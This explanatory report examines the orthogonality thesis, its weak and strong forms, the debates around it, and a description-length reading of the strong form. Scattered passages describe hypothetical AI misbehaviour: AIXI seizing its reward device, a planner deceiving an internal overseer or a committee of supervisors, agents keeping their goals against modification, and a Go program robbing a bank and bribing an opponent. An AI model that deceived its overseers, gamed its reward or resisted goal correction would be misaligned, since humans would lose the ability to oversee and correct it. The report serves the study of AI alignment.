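# The orthogonality thesis and its strong form: whether an AI's design splits into an optimizer and a set of goals

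## What the orthogonality thesis claims, and in which versions

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what the agent could ultimately want. A very capable machine might aim to cure disease or to count grains of sand, and making the sand-counting machine more intelligent would not by itself make it want to cure disease. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the thesis in 2012. He took the word from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without changing its position on the other.

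People who think about advanced AI care about the orthogonality thesis because it challenges the comforting, instinctive thought that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would then be well. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong describes this thought as the thesis's target in an online draft, *General purpose intelligence*. This raises the questions of how strong the thesis must be to dislodge that thought, and whether the same version can support any further conclusions. Writers have stated the thesis in at least half a dozen strengths, and much of the disagreement arises because people defend one version while their opponents attack another.

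### Agents, goals and paperclips

In this debate, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The published version of Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* offers a rough test for whether a system has goals, which is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

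A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent picks the course of action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Intelligence is skill at choosing this way across many situations, whatever the agent's utility function is. This report later uses the term description length, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

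The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent whose utility function counts paperclips. It has to estimate how many paperclips a plan would produce and find plans that would produce many. It may well take up mining or physics, but only because they lead to more paperclips.

Few real agents have a separate utility function that someone could replace. Armstrong points out that the thesis would be trivially true if they all did, but that humans and neural networks do not. For such agents, a utility function is at best a description that an observer writes afterwards.

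### Hume's separation of reason from preference

The idea is much older than the name. David Hume held that reason alone does not settle what to prefer. In his best-known example, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratch on his finger has made no mistake in reasoning. Hume also complained that moral writers shift without notice from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be.

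Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this distinction to machines. *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry he wrote with others, treats an ought-statement as a ranking of outcomes. For example, "it is better to go outside" ranks going out above staying in. "It is sunny" ranks nothing, and one can check whether it is true without ranking anything. The number of paperclips that a plan would yield is likewise a factual matter, so an agent could estimate it very accurately without consulting anyone's idea of what is good. The argument needs only a class of factual questions that an agent can investigate without ranking outcomes. It does not depend on Hume being right that no "ought" follows from an "is".

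In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. A belief that motivated people by itself, perhaps a belief about what is right, would refute the Humean theory but not the orthogonality thesis, because an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override that belief, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring it. The agent might even be so alien that nothing inside it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

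### Bostrom's "in principle"

In Bostrom's formulation, an agent "could in principle" combine "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal". "More or less" leaves room for exceptions, and he gives a few. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. An agent only really has a goal if the goal is connected to the machinery that makes its decisions, and this connection also takes processing power. An intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

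The qualifier "in principle" matters more. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he is claiming these combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. Giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part. So one cannot predict what engineers will build from the thesis alone.

Bostrom writes "intelligence" where other philosophers would write "rationality" because he means something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which an agent can have even if its goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, since the man may plan flawlessly. Bostrom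 handles moral truth in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, an agent could be a brilliant planner while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully.

Bostrom does not propose a test that would refute this version, but his concessions imply one. He already allows for a handful of peculiar exceptions, so a critic would have to show that some broad and ordinary class of goals is incompatible with high intelligence, meaning that no possible mind could be superb at planning and still pursue a goal such as counting sand. This would be very hard to show because the claim is so modest.

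### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong opens his defence by admitting that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His counterexamples are mostly goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals too unwieldy for an agent to pursue effectively, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to look up. He drops any claim about how an agent's goals and intelligence might change together over time. His remaining claim is that, for more or less any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal can exist, as long as the goal is not hopelessly complex and makes no essential reference to how intelligent the agent is.

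"Can be" is ambiguous, so Armstrong distinguishes agents that could exist in theory from agents that people could build. He says his results make the restricted thesis more likely for buildable agents but don't prove it. For those agents, he sets out to prove a weaker claim, that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

He names two opposing positions. *Convergence* is the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. *Incompleteness*, a milder view that would still refute his thesis if true, is that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain large categories of goals.

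The draft of *General purpose intelligence* made a stronger claim than the published paper. In the draft, Incompleteness was the view that *some* goals are out of reach, so one such goal would have refuted the thesis. The draft also said that people able to build human-level AI could build it with any goal, whereas the published abstract refers to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals". Weakening the claim was sensible, but it made the published thesis much harder to refute than Armstrong's original version.

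Armstrong grants that a moral anti-realist might find the orthogonality thesis too obvious to need defending, but he gives examples of views that conflict with it. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or be inconsistent, and A. Kornai has proposed that argument as a starting point for work on AI morality. Mark Waser has argued that certain moralities are attractors, so that any AI will drift towards them from mild starting conditions.

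### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky states the thesis for tractable goals, meaning goals that a capable reasoner could work out how to advance. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not tractable, because the goal contradicts itself. Nor is making a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero, because nobody could work out how to do it. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that is arbitrarily intelligent and pursues that goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", and that building and running it involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal.

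He explains the strong form with a story about aliens who pay humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would easily work out what to do, such as building factories, planning ahead, and remembering to eat lunch. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as humans or a superintelligence paid by the aliens.

Yudkowsky describes what would refute this version. Suppose an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if a defect in its self-examination kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and suppose this defect also made it a worse thinker in general. Then the superintelligence hired to make paperclips would outperform the one that sincerely wanted them, and the strong form would be false. The weak form would survive if the defect only slowed the agent down, but not if it capped the agent's intelligence.

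Yudkowsky counts only the search for actions in the outside world when judging a goal's tractability, so a defender of the thesis cannot attribute every such problem to the difficulty of the goal. If agents had special trouble staying committed to their goals, or designing successors that shared them, whenever the goal was anything other than kindness to sapient life, he would count that trouble as evidence against the thesis. He exempts only goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

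The original copy of the entry, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, mentions a still weaker form in reply to a sceptic's parody. The parody targets the argument that there are so many possible minds that some of them must want paperclips. By the same reasoning, the sceptic says, some must believe that 2 + 2 = 5. But one would expect those minds to be feeble, hard to specify, or unlikely to turn up in the real world. The entry concedes that an argument from the number of possible minds therefore supports at best an "ultraweak" form of orthogonality. It does not define the term, but the meaning is clear enough from context: some possible mind has the goal, and nothing follows about how capable that mind is. This claim is worth little, because a critic could refute it only by showing that no possible mind has the goal.

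### What does not follow

None of these versions implies that all goals are equally likely. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI that counts sand or computes digits of pi than one with human-like values. He also thinks people can predict what a superintelligence will want by considering what its designers intended, if they are competent, or, if the machine began as a copy of a human brain, what that person wanted. They can also work out which instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal.

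The orthogonality thesis requires at least one suitable design for each goal, so not every design has to accept every goal. For example, AIXI-tl is a theoretical agent built around a reward signal, and Yudkowsky notes that it would be hard to rework it to pursue a goal about the amount of diamond in the world instead of its own inputs.

The orthogonality thesis does not imply moral relativism. On Yudkowsky's account, a paperclip maximizer computes how many paperclips will exist and has no theory of the good, so it isn't taking a side in a moral dispute. Watching it work would teach someone a lot about paperclips, but not whether they matter more than people. A moral realist can accept both the thesis and this account of the maximizer.

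One metaethical view does conflict with the thesis. Yudkowsky calls it universalist moral internalism, and it holds that, by the definition of rightness, any being that knows what is right must be moved by it. Most philosophers use "internalism" for a milder view. A reader on Arbital comments that this ordinary view concerns what people commit themselves to when they call an act right, and that it is compatible with orthogonality. If the agent lacks the faculty Bostrom describes, the universalist and the orthogonalist could both be right, because the agent would not fully understand morality. Yudkowsky thinks it is a verbal manoeuvre to insist that an agent does not "truly" understand morality when it can predict with extreme accuracy everything humans will say and think about it. His objection is reasonable if the question is what the agent will do.

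### Possibility and likelihood

No version of the orthogonality thesis claims that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, but most people will take "orthogonal" to mean that, and the wording of the thesis's defenders encourages them to. Bostrom writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals", and Armstrong's abstract uses similar language. Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, *Orthogonality thesis*, first defines the thesis as the view that intelligence and motivation are "not mutually interdependent", and only in the next sentence as a claim about which combinations of the two an agent could in principle have.

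A critic within the effective altruism community has raised a serious objection based on this ambiguity. The critic says that defenders of the thesis, when challenged, claim only that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is theoretically possible, but otherwise argue as if they had established something much stronger. Sometimes the stronger claim is that AI has a substantial chance of being hostile. At other times it is that intelligence carries no information about motivation, so a superintelligence amounts to a random draw from an enormous space of goals and will almost certainly be bad for humans. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments address whether such pairings are possible and give almost no support to claims about how likely they are.

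To gauge how common the mistake was, the critic asked readers what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals. Of 16 respondents, 14 chose no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. The sample is tiny, and some respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly implies the other, in which case they were right. When the critic reworded the poll, 10 of 13 people picked answers about theoretical possibility, but by then a commenter had said that the statistical reading was clearly false. The critic guesses that between 20% and 80% of community members who know the thesis take it to assert independence, and the polls don't support a narrower estimate.

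A reader on Arbital raises a related but more serious objection by asking what the space of goals is supposed to contain. If it contains whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology. If it contains whatever goals current theory has not yet excluded, the thesis is probably false, because theory will go on excluding goals. It already excludes circular preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Yudkowsky replies that nothing he wants from the thesis depends on circular preferences, since excluding them still leaves both the friendly AI and the paperclip maximizer. This is a good answer about circular preferences, but it leaves open how many more goals a better theory of intelligence would exclude.

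Defenders can answer the main charge by saying that the thesis was only ever about possible agents, and the texts support them. Bostrom makes this point in a footnote. Yudkowsky presents the thesis as a claim about "the logical design space of possible cognitive agents". He wants it as a premise for two propositions: that people can build a nice AI, and that if they try and fail, the AI will not become nice on its own. Armstrong tells AI designers that the thesis matters to them mainly as a warning, because high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

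The reply accurately describes what these authors claimed, but it is less convincing as a description of how people use the thesis, and Armstrong himself wavers. Shortly before that remark to designers, he writes that his weakest version keeps "nearly all the relevant practical implications" of the strong one. That is true if the only practical implication is the warning. Anyone who wants to conclude that a catastrophe is probable must argue separately for further premises about how people build AI systems and what goals those methods tend to produce.

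### Why forecasts turn on the strong form

The weak form could be true and still make no practical difference. If paperclip maximizers were possible but each needed a thousand times the computing power of an equally capable agent with some other goal, hardly anyone would build one, and its rivals would soon outcompete it. A forecaster could then mostly ignore paperclip maximizers.

The strong form holds that an intelligent agent is no harder to create with one goal than with another that is equally tractable. If this is true, what intelligence requires gives forecasters no reason to expect one such goal over another, and they have to look at what developers aim for and what their methods reward. If it is false, agents with some goals are harder to create, and that extra difficulty is evidence about which agents will exist. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, objects to the phrase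 "could in principle" in Bostrom's wording, since a combination of intelligence and goal may exist mathematically and yet be far less natural than similar combinations. She reads the strong form as a claim about the length of an agent's code, because code length affects how likely an agent is to arise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) also separates logical possibility from empirical reality, and bases its argument on which goals have the advantage among agents that must compete and persist.

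Versions of the thesis differ in how much efficiency an agent can lose because of its goals. In the comments on Arbital, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent may be a dumb search on a gigantic computer or has to use its resources efficiently. He says the efficient reading is the relevant one for forecasting. Yudkowsky proposes counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter version, in which the gap shrinks towards zero as systems grow more sophisticated. Yudkowsky puts his confidence in the thesis at 99%. Christiano thinks that is too high even if the standard drops to 50% efficiency, though at that level he would call the thesis very likely.

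Christiano also gives a toy model of how much a small gap in productivity would matter. Two projects race, the more productive one takes over the world, and luck typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time, which he calls regrettable but far from catastrophic. He worries more that people estimate such gaps badly, and will argue that some approach is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%. He also doesn't expect a failure of orthogonality to be good news, because he thinks the goal that would be too inefficient to pursue is much more likely to be human values than paperclips.

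## Why a capable agent with almost any goal can exist

The weak form of the thesis claims only that at least one agent is possible for each tractable goal, even if that agent wastes enormous amounts of computing power. Arbital's entry lists several arguments, roughly from weakest to strongest, that differ greatly in how much they prove.

An argument for the weak form must not also support implausible conclusions. The sceptic's parody gives one test, because a good argument should not work equally well for a brilliant planner who believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Circular preferences give another. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is holding C. She will pay a little to swap C for B, pay again to swap B for A, and pay a third time to get C back. Nobody would expect an agent with such preferences to achieve much, so the argument should not imply that a capable agent could have them.

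### The size of the space of possible minds

Human minds are more alike than they seem. Bostrom imagines the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side, and doubts that an onlooker could tell which was whose. Artificial minds could differ from human minds far more than human minds differ from each other. In Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky supposes that it takes a million bits to specify a mind. That allows 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that no mind has a certain property has that many chances to be false.

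As the parody showed, the same reasoning works for any property, so the argument fails both checks. One reader on Arbital compares it to saying that, with so many integers, at least one must have two different prime factorizations. A theorem proves that none does, even though there are infinitely many integers. Yudkowsky accepts that counting minds doesn't settle the matter. He keeps the argument because it breaks the habit of asking what "AI" will want, as if AI were a single foreign tribe. It does that well, but a theorem linking intelligence to goals could still exist.

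### Predicting without ranking

Hume's distinction between facts and rankings gives more support, depending on how one uses it. In one version, every preference has a cause inside the mind that holds it. Different causes would produce a different preference, so some possible mind prefers making paperclips to curing cancer. Each step is true, but the same steps also show that some possible mind denies that 2 + 2 = 4. This version repeats the argument from the number of minds.

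A better version is based on what rankings do inside an agent. To predict how quarks behave, an agent doesn't need to know which arrangement of quarks is preferable, because being preferable isn't a property of quarks. A designer could therefore change how the agent ranks outcomes without making its predictions worse. Changing its arithmetic would make them worse, since the predictions depend on it. This version passes the arithmetic check but fails the other, because an agent could predict quarks perfectly and still rank outcomes in a circle.

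An agent with limited time has to rank the experiments it could run and the questions it could think about. Arbital's entry also concedes that a defender of the thesis still has to show that ranking them by their usefulness for making paperclips would be good enough.

A paperclip maximizer doesn't need a separate love of science to study physics. If it estimates consequences at least as well as its critics do, it will see that physics leads to more paperclips in the long run, and will study it for that reason. Critics have argued that such an agent would have no curiosity, so it would attend only to paperclips, never discover electromagnetism, and fall behind more inquisitive agents. But this objection assumes that the critics know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does.

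This reply closes the gap, but it doesn't work for either of the bad cases. Someone who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 can't plan around the error, because she plans with the same arithmetic. An agent with circular preferences has no fixed goal for its research to serve. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments for convergent instrumental goals need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Here it is enough to say that research promotes paperclips if it raises the number the agent can expect. However, the reply assumes that the agent is already a good planner, so it removes an objection to such an agent without showing that one can exist.

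### Working for aliens, or at gunpoint

The story of the aliens who pay for paperclips starts with humans, who are planners we know exist. Humans would plan for paperclips as well as for anything else, so having paperclips as a goal does not interfere with thinking. The same argument does not show that a capable agent could believe that 2 + 2 = 5 or have circular preferences. If aliens paid people to announce that 2 + 2 = 5, sensible employees would still use 4 in their own calculations. Aliens with circular preferences could not tell their employees which outcome would earn the most.

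A reader on Arbital objects that the story is about how hard a goal is to achieve, not how hard it is to have, because the humans in it want money and work on paperclips only to get it.

Armstrong has a design that partly answers this. Some people would do almost anything with a gun to their heads, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. So he puts the gunman and the victim inside one AI. The victim is a capable planner that cares above all about its own survival. The gunman can be quite stupid, because it only has to measure progress towards a chosen goal and punish or erase the planner when progress is poor. Seen from outside, the whole system pursues the chosen goal. Whether it really has that goal depends on whether the planner's belief about the gunman can take the place of valuing the goal.

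The design also becomes less reliable as the planner gets smarter, because a clever enough victim would deceive the gunman. Armstrong admits that a related scheme, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence is "fantastically superhuman" and can trick any group of overseers. These arguments make a strong case that agents of roughly human ability can have almost any goal, but the case is weaker for agents far beyond that level.

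### Gandhi and the murder pill

A thought experiment about Gandhi is the standard answer to the objection that an agent would lose a strange goal once it became intelligent enough to rewrite itself. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that he would murder some after taking it. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become a lover of sapient life, because its future self would make fewer paperclips.

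The same defense works less well for false beliefs, because accurate beliefs help with nearly any goal. Someone who thinks the sky is green will expect a future self who thinks it is blue to be mistaken, and so will refuse to become that person. But if she thinks she might be wrong, she has a reason to look up and believe what she sees. A paperclip maximizer has no such reason to let a sensor reading decide whether it keeps wanting paperclips.

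The Gandhi example may make the argument look stronger than it is. Gandhi thinks murder is wrong, which gives him a reason to avoid becoming a murderer, but a paperclip maximizer has no such moral reason to keep its goal. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, one of its authors says that a defence of goal preservation can't rely on moral reasons like Gandhi's. The paper itself raises a deeper problem. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means to their ends. An agent that drops a goal no longer has that end, so it isn't failing to take the means to it, and at no point is giving up the goal instrumentally irrational.

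This is a good objection to the claim that rationality *requires* agents to keep their goals. It has less force against an agent that ranks its actions by how many paperclips will ever exist. Such an agent would rank rewriting its goals low, as it would any action that leads to fewer paperclips. The weak form requires only that some agents keep their goals, even if others can drop theirs without being irrational.

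An agent would also sometimes take the pill and change its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that would benefit if a woman, Alice, were nice to it. The AI promises her a reward, but once she has been nice, it would gain nothing by keeping its promise. Alice foresees this and is mean instead. If the AI could visibly rewrite its utility function so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would trust it, and it would do better by the standard of its original utility function. This works only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would not need to do this.

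Miller and colleagues present such cases as counterexamples to a "strong" orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in *every* environment. (Yudkowsky's strong form is a different claim.) The cases do not refute the version on which each pairing is possible in *some* environment, which is all the weak form requires.

The reader who brought up integers also objects that Gandhi's refusal suggests agents will try to keep their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent that kept its circular preferences would stay weak because of them. To show that wanting paperclips isn't a similar handicap, a defender has to describe the agent in more detail.

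### Writing the agent down

The most direct argument is to write out an agent whose goal is a blank to fill in. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for what to do given what the agent has observed. Let o be a possible outcome, P(o | π) the probability of that outcome if the agent follows the policy, and U(o) the utility of the outcome. The agent follows the policy

π* = argmax over π of Σₒ P(o | π) · U(o)

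The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. All of its knowledge is in P, and its goal is in U. One can set U to the number of paperclips or the number of happy people without changing the rest of the formula.

The formula passes both checks. No assignment of numbers makes U(A) greater than U(B), U(B) greater than U(C), and U(C) greater than U(A), so U can't represent circular preferences. The belief that 2 + 2 = 5 would have to go into P, where it would make the predictions inaccurate.

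AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, looks similar but has a less flexible slot. One can write its choice, in simplified form, as

π* = argmax over π of Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)

Here q is any program that could be generating what AIXI observes, ℓ(q) is the length of that program in bits, and r₁ to r_m are the rewards that AIXI would receive over m steps if q were the true program. Shorter programs get more weight. Armstrong argues that AIXI can be given any measurable goal, because someone could build a device that sends it a reward whenever the world moves closer to that goal.

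But AIXI only adds up rewards. If seizing the device and setting it to maximum would yield more reward than making paperclips, AIXI will seize the device. The agent in the earlier formula would gain nothing by this, because its utility depends on paperclips and not on a signal about them. That agent, however, needs something in its picture of the world that corresponds to "paperclip", which could cause difficulty if that picture changed.

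Neither agent could run on a real computer. The first has to assess every policy against every outcome. AIXI has to consider infinitely many programs, and no computation can do that exactly. The variant AIXI-tl is computable because it limits the length and running time of the programs, but its workload still doubles with every extra bit of permitted length. Christiano, commenting on Arbital, calls the case of unbounded agents the only robust argument for orthogonality, and finds even that "a bit dicey". He adds that the argument has no bearing on how efficient a bounded agent could be.

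### From impossible agents to possible ones

Armstrong tries to argue from these agents to ones that could exist. He imagines something like AIXI, with impossible resources and some goal G, designing an AI to pursue G in the real world. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have goal G must hold that this designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society with a million years and vast resources would fail, as would every possible course of training or evolution.

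As Armstrong says, these extraordinary-sounding commitments all follow from the first claim, that no efficient agent with goal G can exist, so they add little evidence against it. Similarly, a million years of effort wouldn't produce an integer with two prime factorizations, because none exists. One item on his list does count against the claim independently. It says that a rich society that badly wanted G would be unable to pursue it, which conflicts with what everyone knows about people, as the story of the aliens also suggests.

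His argument from oracles is better. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a policy would lead to. If a human-level AI with goal G asks the oracle about each of its options and chooses the best one for G, the two together form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, so a critic who says oracles are impossible would have to explain why this ability works only for certain goals. However, the human-level AI can ask only about plans it thinks of, unless the oracle can suggest plans too.

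The simple formulas don't cover agents that modify themselves. Researchers have studied these as "tiling" agents, which build successors that share their goals. According to Arbital's entry, by early 2017 they could specify agents that reason about themselves, keep their preferences stable, and cope with uncertainty about mathematical facts they haven't worked out. Researchers could freely choose the utility function in every specification.

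The computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements that the agent considers. If it grows as 2^(2^n), a size of 5 already takes about four billion steps, and a size of 10 takes a number of steps with more than 300 digits. These agents answer the worry that self-reflection must destroy strange goals, but they are no closer to being practical. According to the entry, a critic would now have to claim that researchers can make such designs efficient for protecting sapient life but not for making paperclips. That would be an odd discovery, but nobody has shown that the efficiency gains would be equally available for every goal.

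### Goals that don't fit

The thesis already excludes intractable goals, goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals that dictate how the agent must think. Two other kinds of exception are less straightforward.

Yudkowsky excludes contradictory goals, but Armstrong thinks an agent can have them. For example, an AI could try to disprove a basic rule of logic. It would soon realize that this requires proving logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Yudkowsky and Armstrong can both be right, because an agent could hold a goal, as Armstrong claims, without being able to advance it, which is what Yudkowsky is asking about.

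Some self-referential goals don't fit either. A Gödel statement for a consistent reasoner is a true statement that the reasoner cannot prove. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Each time the agent improves, its goal becomes proving the Gödel statement of a still more intelligent version of itself, which it again cannot do.

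More goals may be self-referential than it seems. An agent that is part of the world stores its beliefs about the world in physical memory, so a goal about the whole world is partly a goal about that memory. For most goals this is harmless, because accurate beliefs help the agent achieve them. It is a problem only if the goal requires those beliefs to be false, or requires the memory to be turned into something else before the agent has finished its work.

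### Would a superintelligence see that paperclips are pointless?

Many people think these constructions miss the point, because a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would then pursue happiness. Some add that a superintelligence would have to learn many truths that no sensor can detect, such as those of calculus, and they see no reason why it would fail to learn moral truths.

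According to Häggström (2021) in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, this objection requires that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that any such agent that learns it is compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute each part, and the objection fails if any part is false.

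The argument from mathematics supports only the claim that the AI would learn the moral truth, and only weakly. Errors in mathematics tend to show up as contradictions or failed predictions, but a false moral outlook may be consistent and predict everything correctly, so a moral realist can doubt that intelligence alone would expose it. Even if the AI did learn the moral truth, it would still have to care about it. Häggström imagines an AI, built to win at the board game Go, which works out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. It could accept this and carry on, because it cares about Go and not about the commandments.

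The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximize paperclips. He now admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable goals of that kind are possible, and the Tall Order would make them impossible.

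The explicit formula avoids the circle. If the agent in that formula learned a moral truth, its probabilities might change, but U would stay the same because no step in the calculation turns new knowledge into a new goal. Someone could deny that such an agent truly understands morality, but it would still make paperclips. A stronger objection is that every agent of this type must be worse at planning than one that morality can motivate. That objection needs an example of something the paperclip maximizer can't work out, and nobody in this debate has produced one.

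Armstrong suggested to Häggström that they think of an AI's goal as moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order implies that it could settle in only one place. A third possibility is that it could settle in a moderate number of places, in which case designers would have to make sure that the AI started near a good one.

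### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom means it but object to its role in a larger argument. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

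They claim that "intelligence" changes its meaning halfway through the argument. The first premise is about *general* intelligence, a greater version of what humans have, and humans can reflect on and revise their goals. The thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, skill at achieving a given goal. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if it has one, they argue, at least one of the premises is false.

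Müller and Cannon argue that the risk argument cannot use instrumental intelligence throughout, because a chess program, however good, has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and consider, say, its electricity supply. They regard stepping back as a mark of general intelligence, and ask why an AI that can do it would stop before questioning its goal. They imagine a much-improved version of AlphaGo, the Go program. Defenders of the risk argument think it might decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but apparently would never decide that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first decision and rule out the second.

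Häggström replies that the AI could consider all of these thoughts without concluding that they are true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", then nothing matters more than winning. If it means something else, the AI may agree that other things matter more and still not be motivated to act on that. Müller and Cannon would call this relativism about goals, and they think anyone who relies on it should say so and defend it. Häggström answers that agents could differ in this way even if there were an objective morality, unless the whole Tall Order were true.

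The formula shows that the line between thinking more widely about a task and questioning its goal isn't arbitrary. When the chess program starts to think about electricity, it considers more policies and predicts more of their effects, which changes π and P. Questioning the goal would mean changing U, and a designer can allow the first kind of change without the second. Müller and Cannon still have a point about minds like ours, because humans can both step back from a task and question its purpose. The formula doesn't guarantee that practical ways of building general intelligence would separate the two abilities. This doesn't affect the weak form, which needs only one possible design, but it matters for the risk argument, which is about the machines that people will actually build.

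## Description length and the sum of optimizer and goals

Anyone who wants to test the strong form, which says that an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of its goal, needs a way to measure difficulty. Taylor uses code length, and takes the strong form to imply that an agent with a given level of intelligence and a given goal needs about as much code as the intelligence plus the goal, plus a constant. In symbols,

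K(AI) = K(optimizer) + K(goals) + constant

Taylor states this in words rather than symbols and presents it as her own interpretation. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry doesn't include the sum, so the equation is only one way to make the strong form precise, and it could be false even if his claim is true.

### The shortest program

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, define K(x) as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

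K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length, and U is a fixed universal computer, one that can simulate any other. No valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program, so U can detect where each program ends.

Regular strings can be produced by short programs. For example, producing the first million digits of π takes only a fixed program for computing π and about 30 bits to specify the number of digits. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. At most one record in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the record.

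An agent is a function from what it has observed to what it does, and K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. K(AI) is therefore the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly as the AI does, regardless of how long the program its builders wrote is.

The value of K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A Java program can run on a LISP computer with a Java-to-LISP compiler in front of it. The compiler adds the same number of bits whatever the program prints, so K in LISP exceeds K in Java by at most that number. That number can still be large compared with the length of a short goal. For example, the goal of maximizing paperclips would take only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for it. Small differences in K between two goals may therefore reflect only the choice of language.

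K is also uncomputable, which means that no program can compute the description length of every string. A working program for x proves that K(x) is at most the length of that program, but in general no one can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. Engineers could therefore show that an agent is at least as simple as the sum implies by writing a program for it no longer than that sum, but they could not, in general, rule out that the agent is simpler still.

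### The upper bound

Suppose there is a program O with a blank for a goal. Whatever goal description G someone puts in the blank, within some wide class, the result is an agent that pursues G well. One can then write a program for the agent as follows:

1. Write down the shortest program for O, which takes K(O) bits.
2. Write down the shortest program for G, which takes K(G) bits.
3. Put a short instruction in front that tells the computer to run both programs, insert G into O's blank, and start the result. This takes c bits.

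The finished program is K(O) + K(G) + c bits long. The shortest program for the agent cannot be longer than this one, so

K(AI) ≤ K(O) + K(G) + c

This is the upper-bound reading of the strong form. It uses two standard rules, which Marcus Hutter lists in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Up to a constant, describing two things together takes no more bits than describing them separately, and applying a computable function to something adds at most the length of the function to the description.

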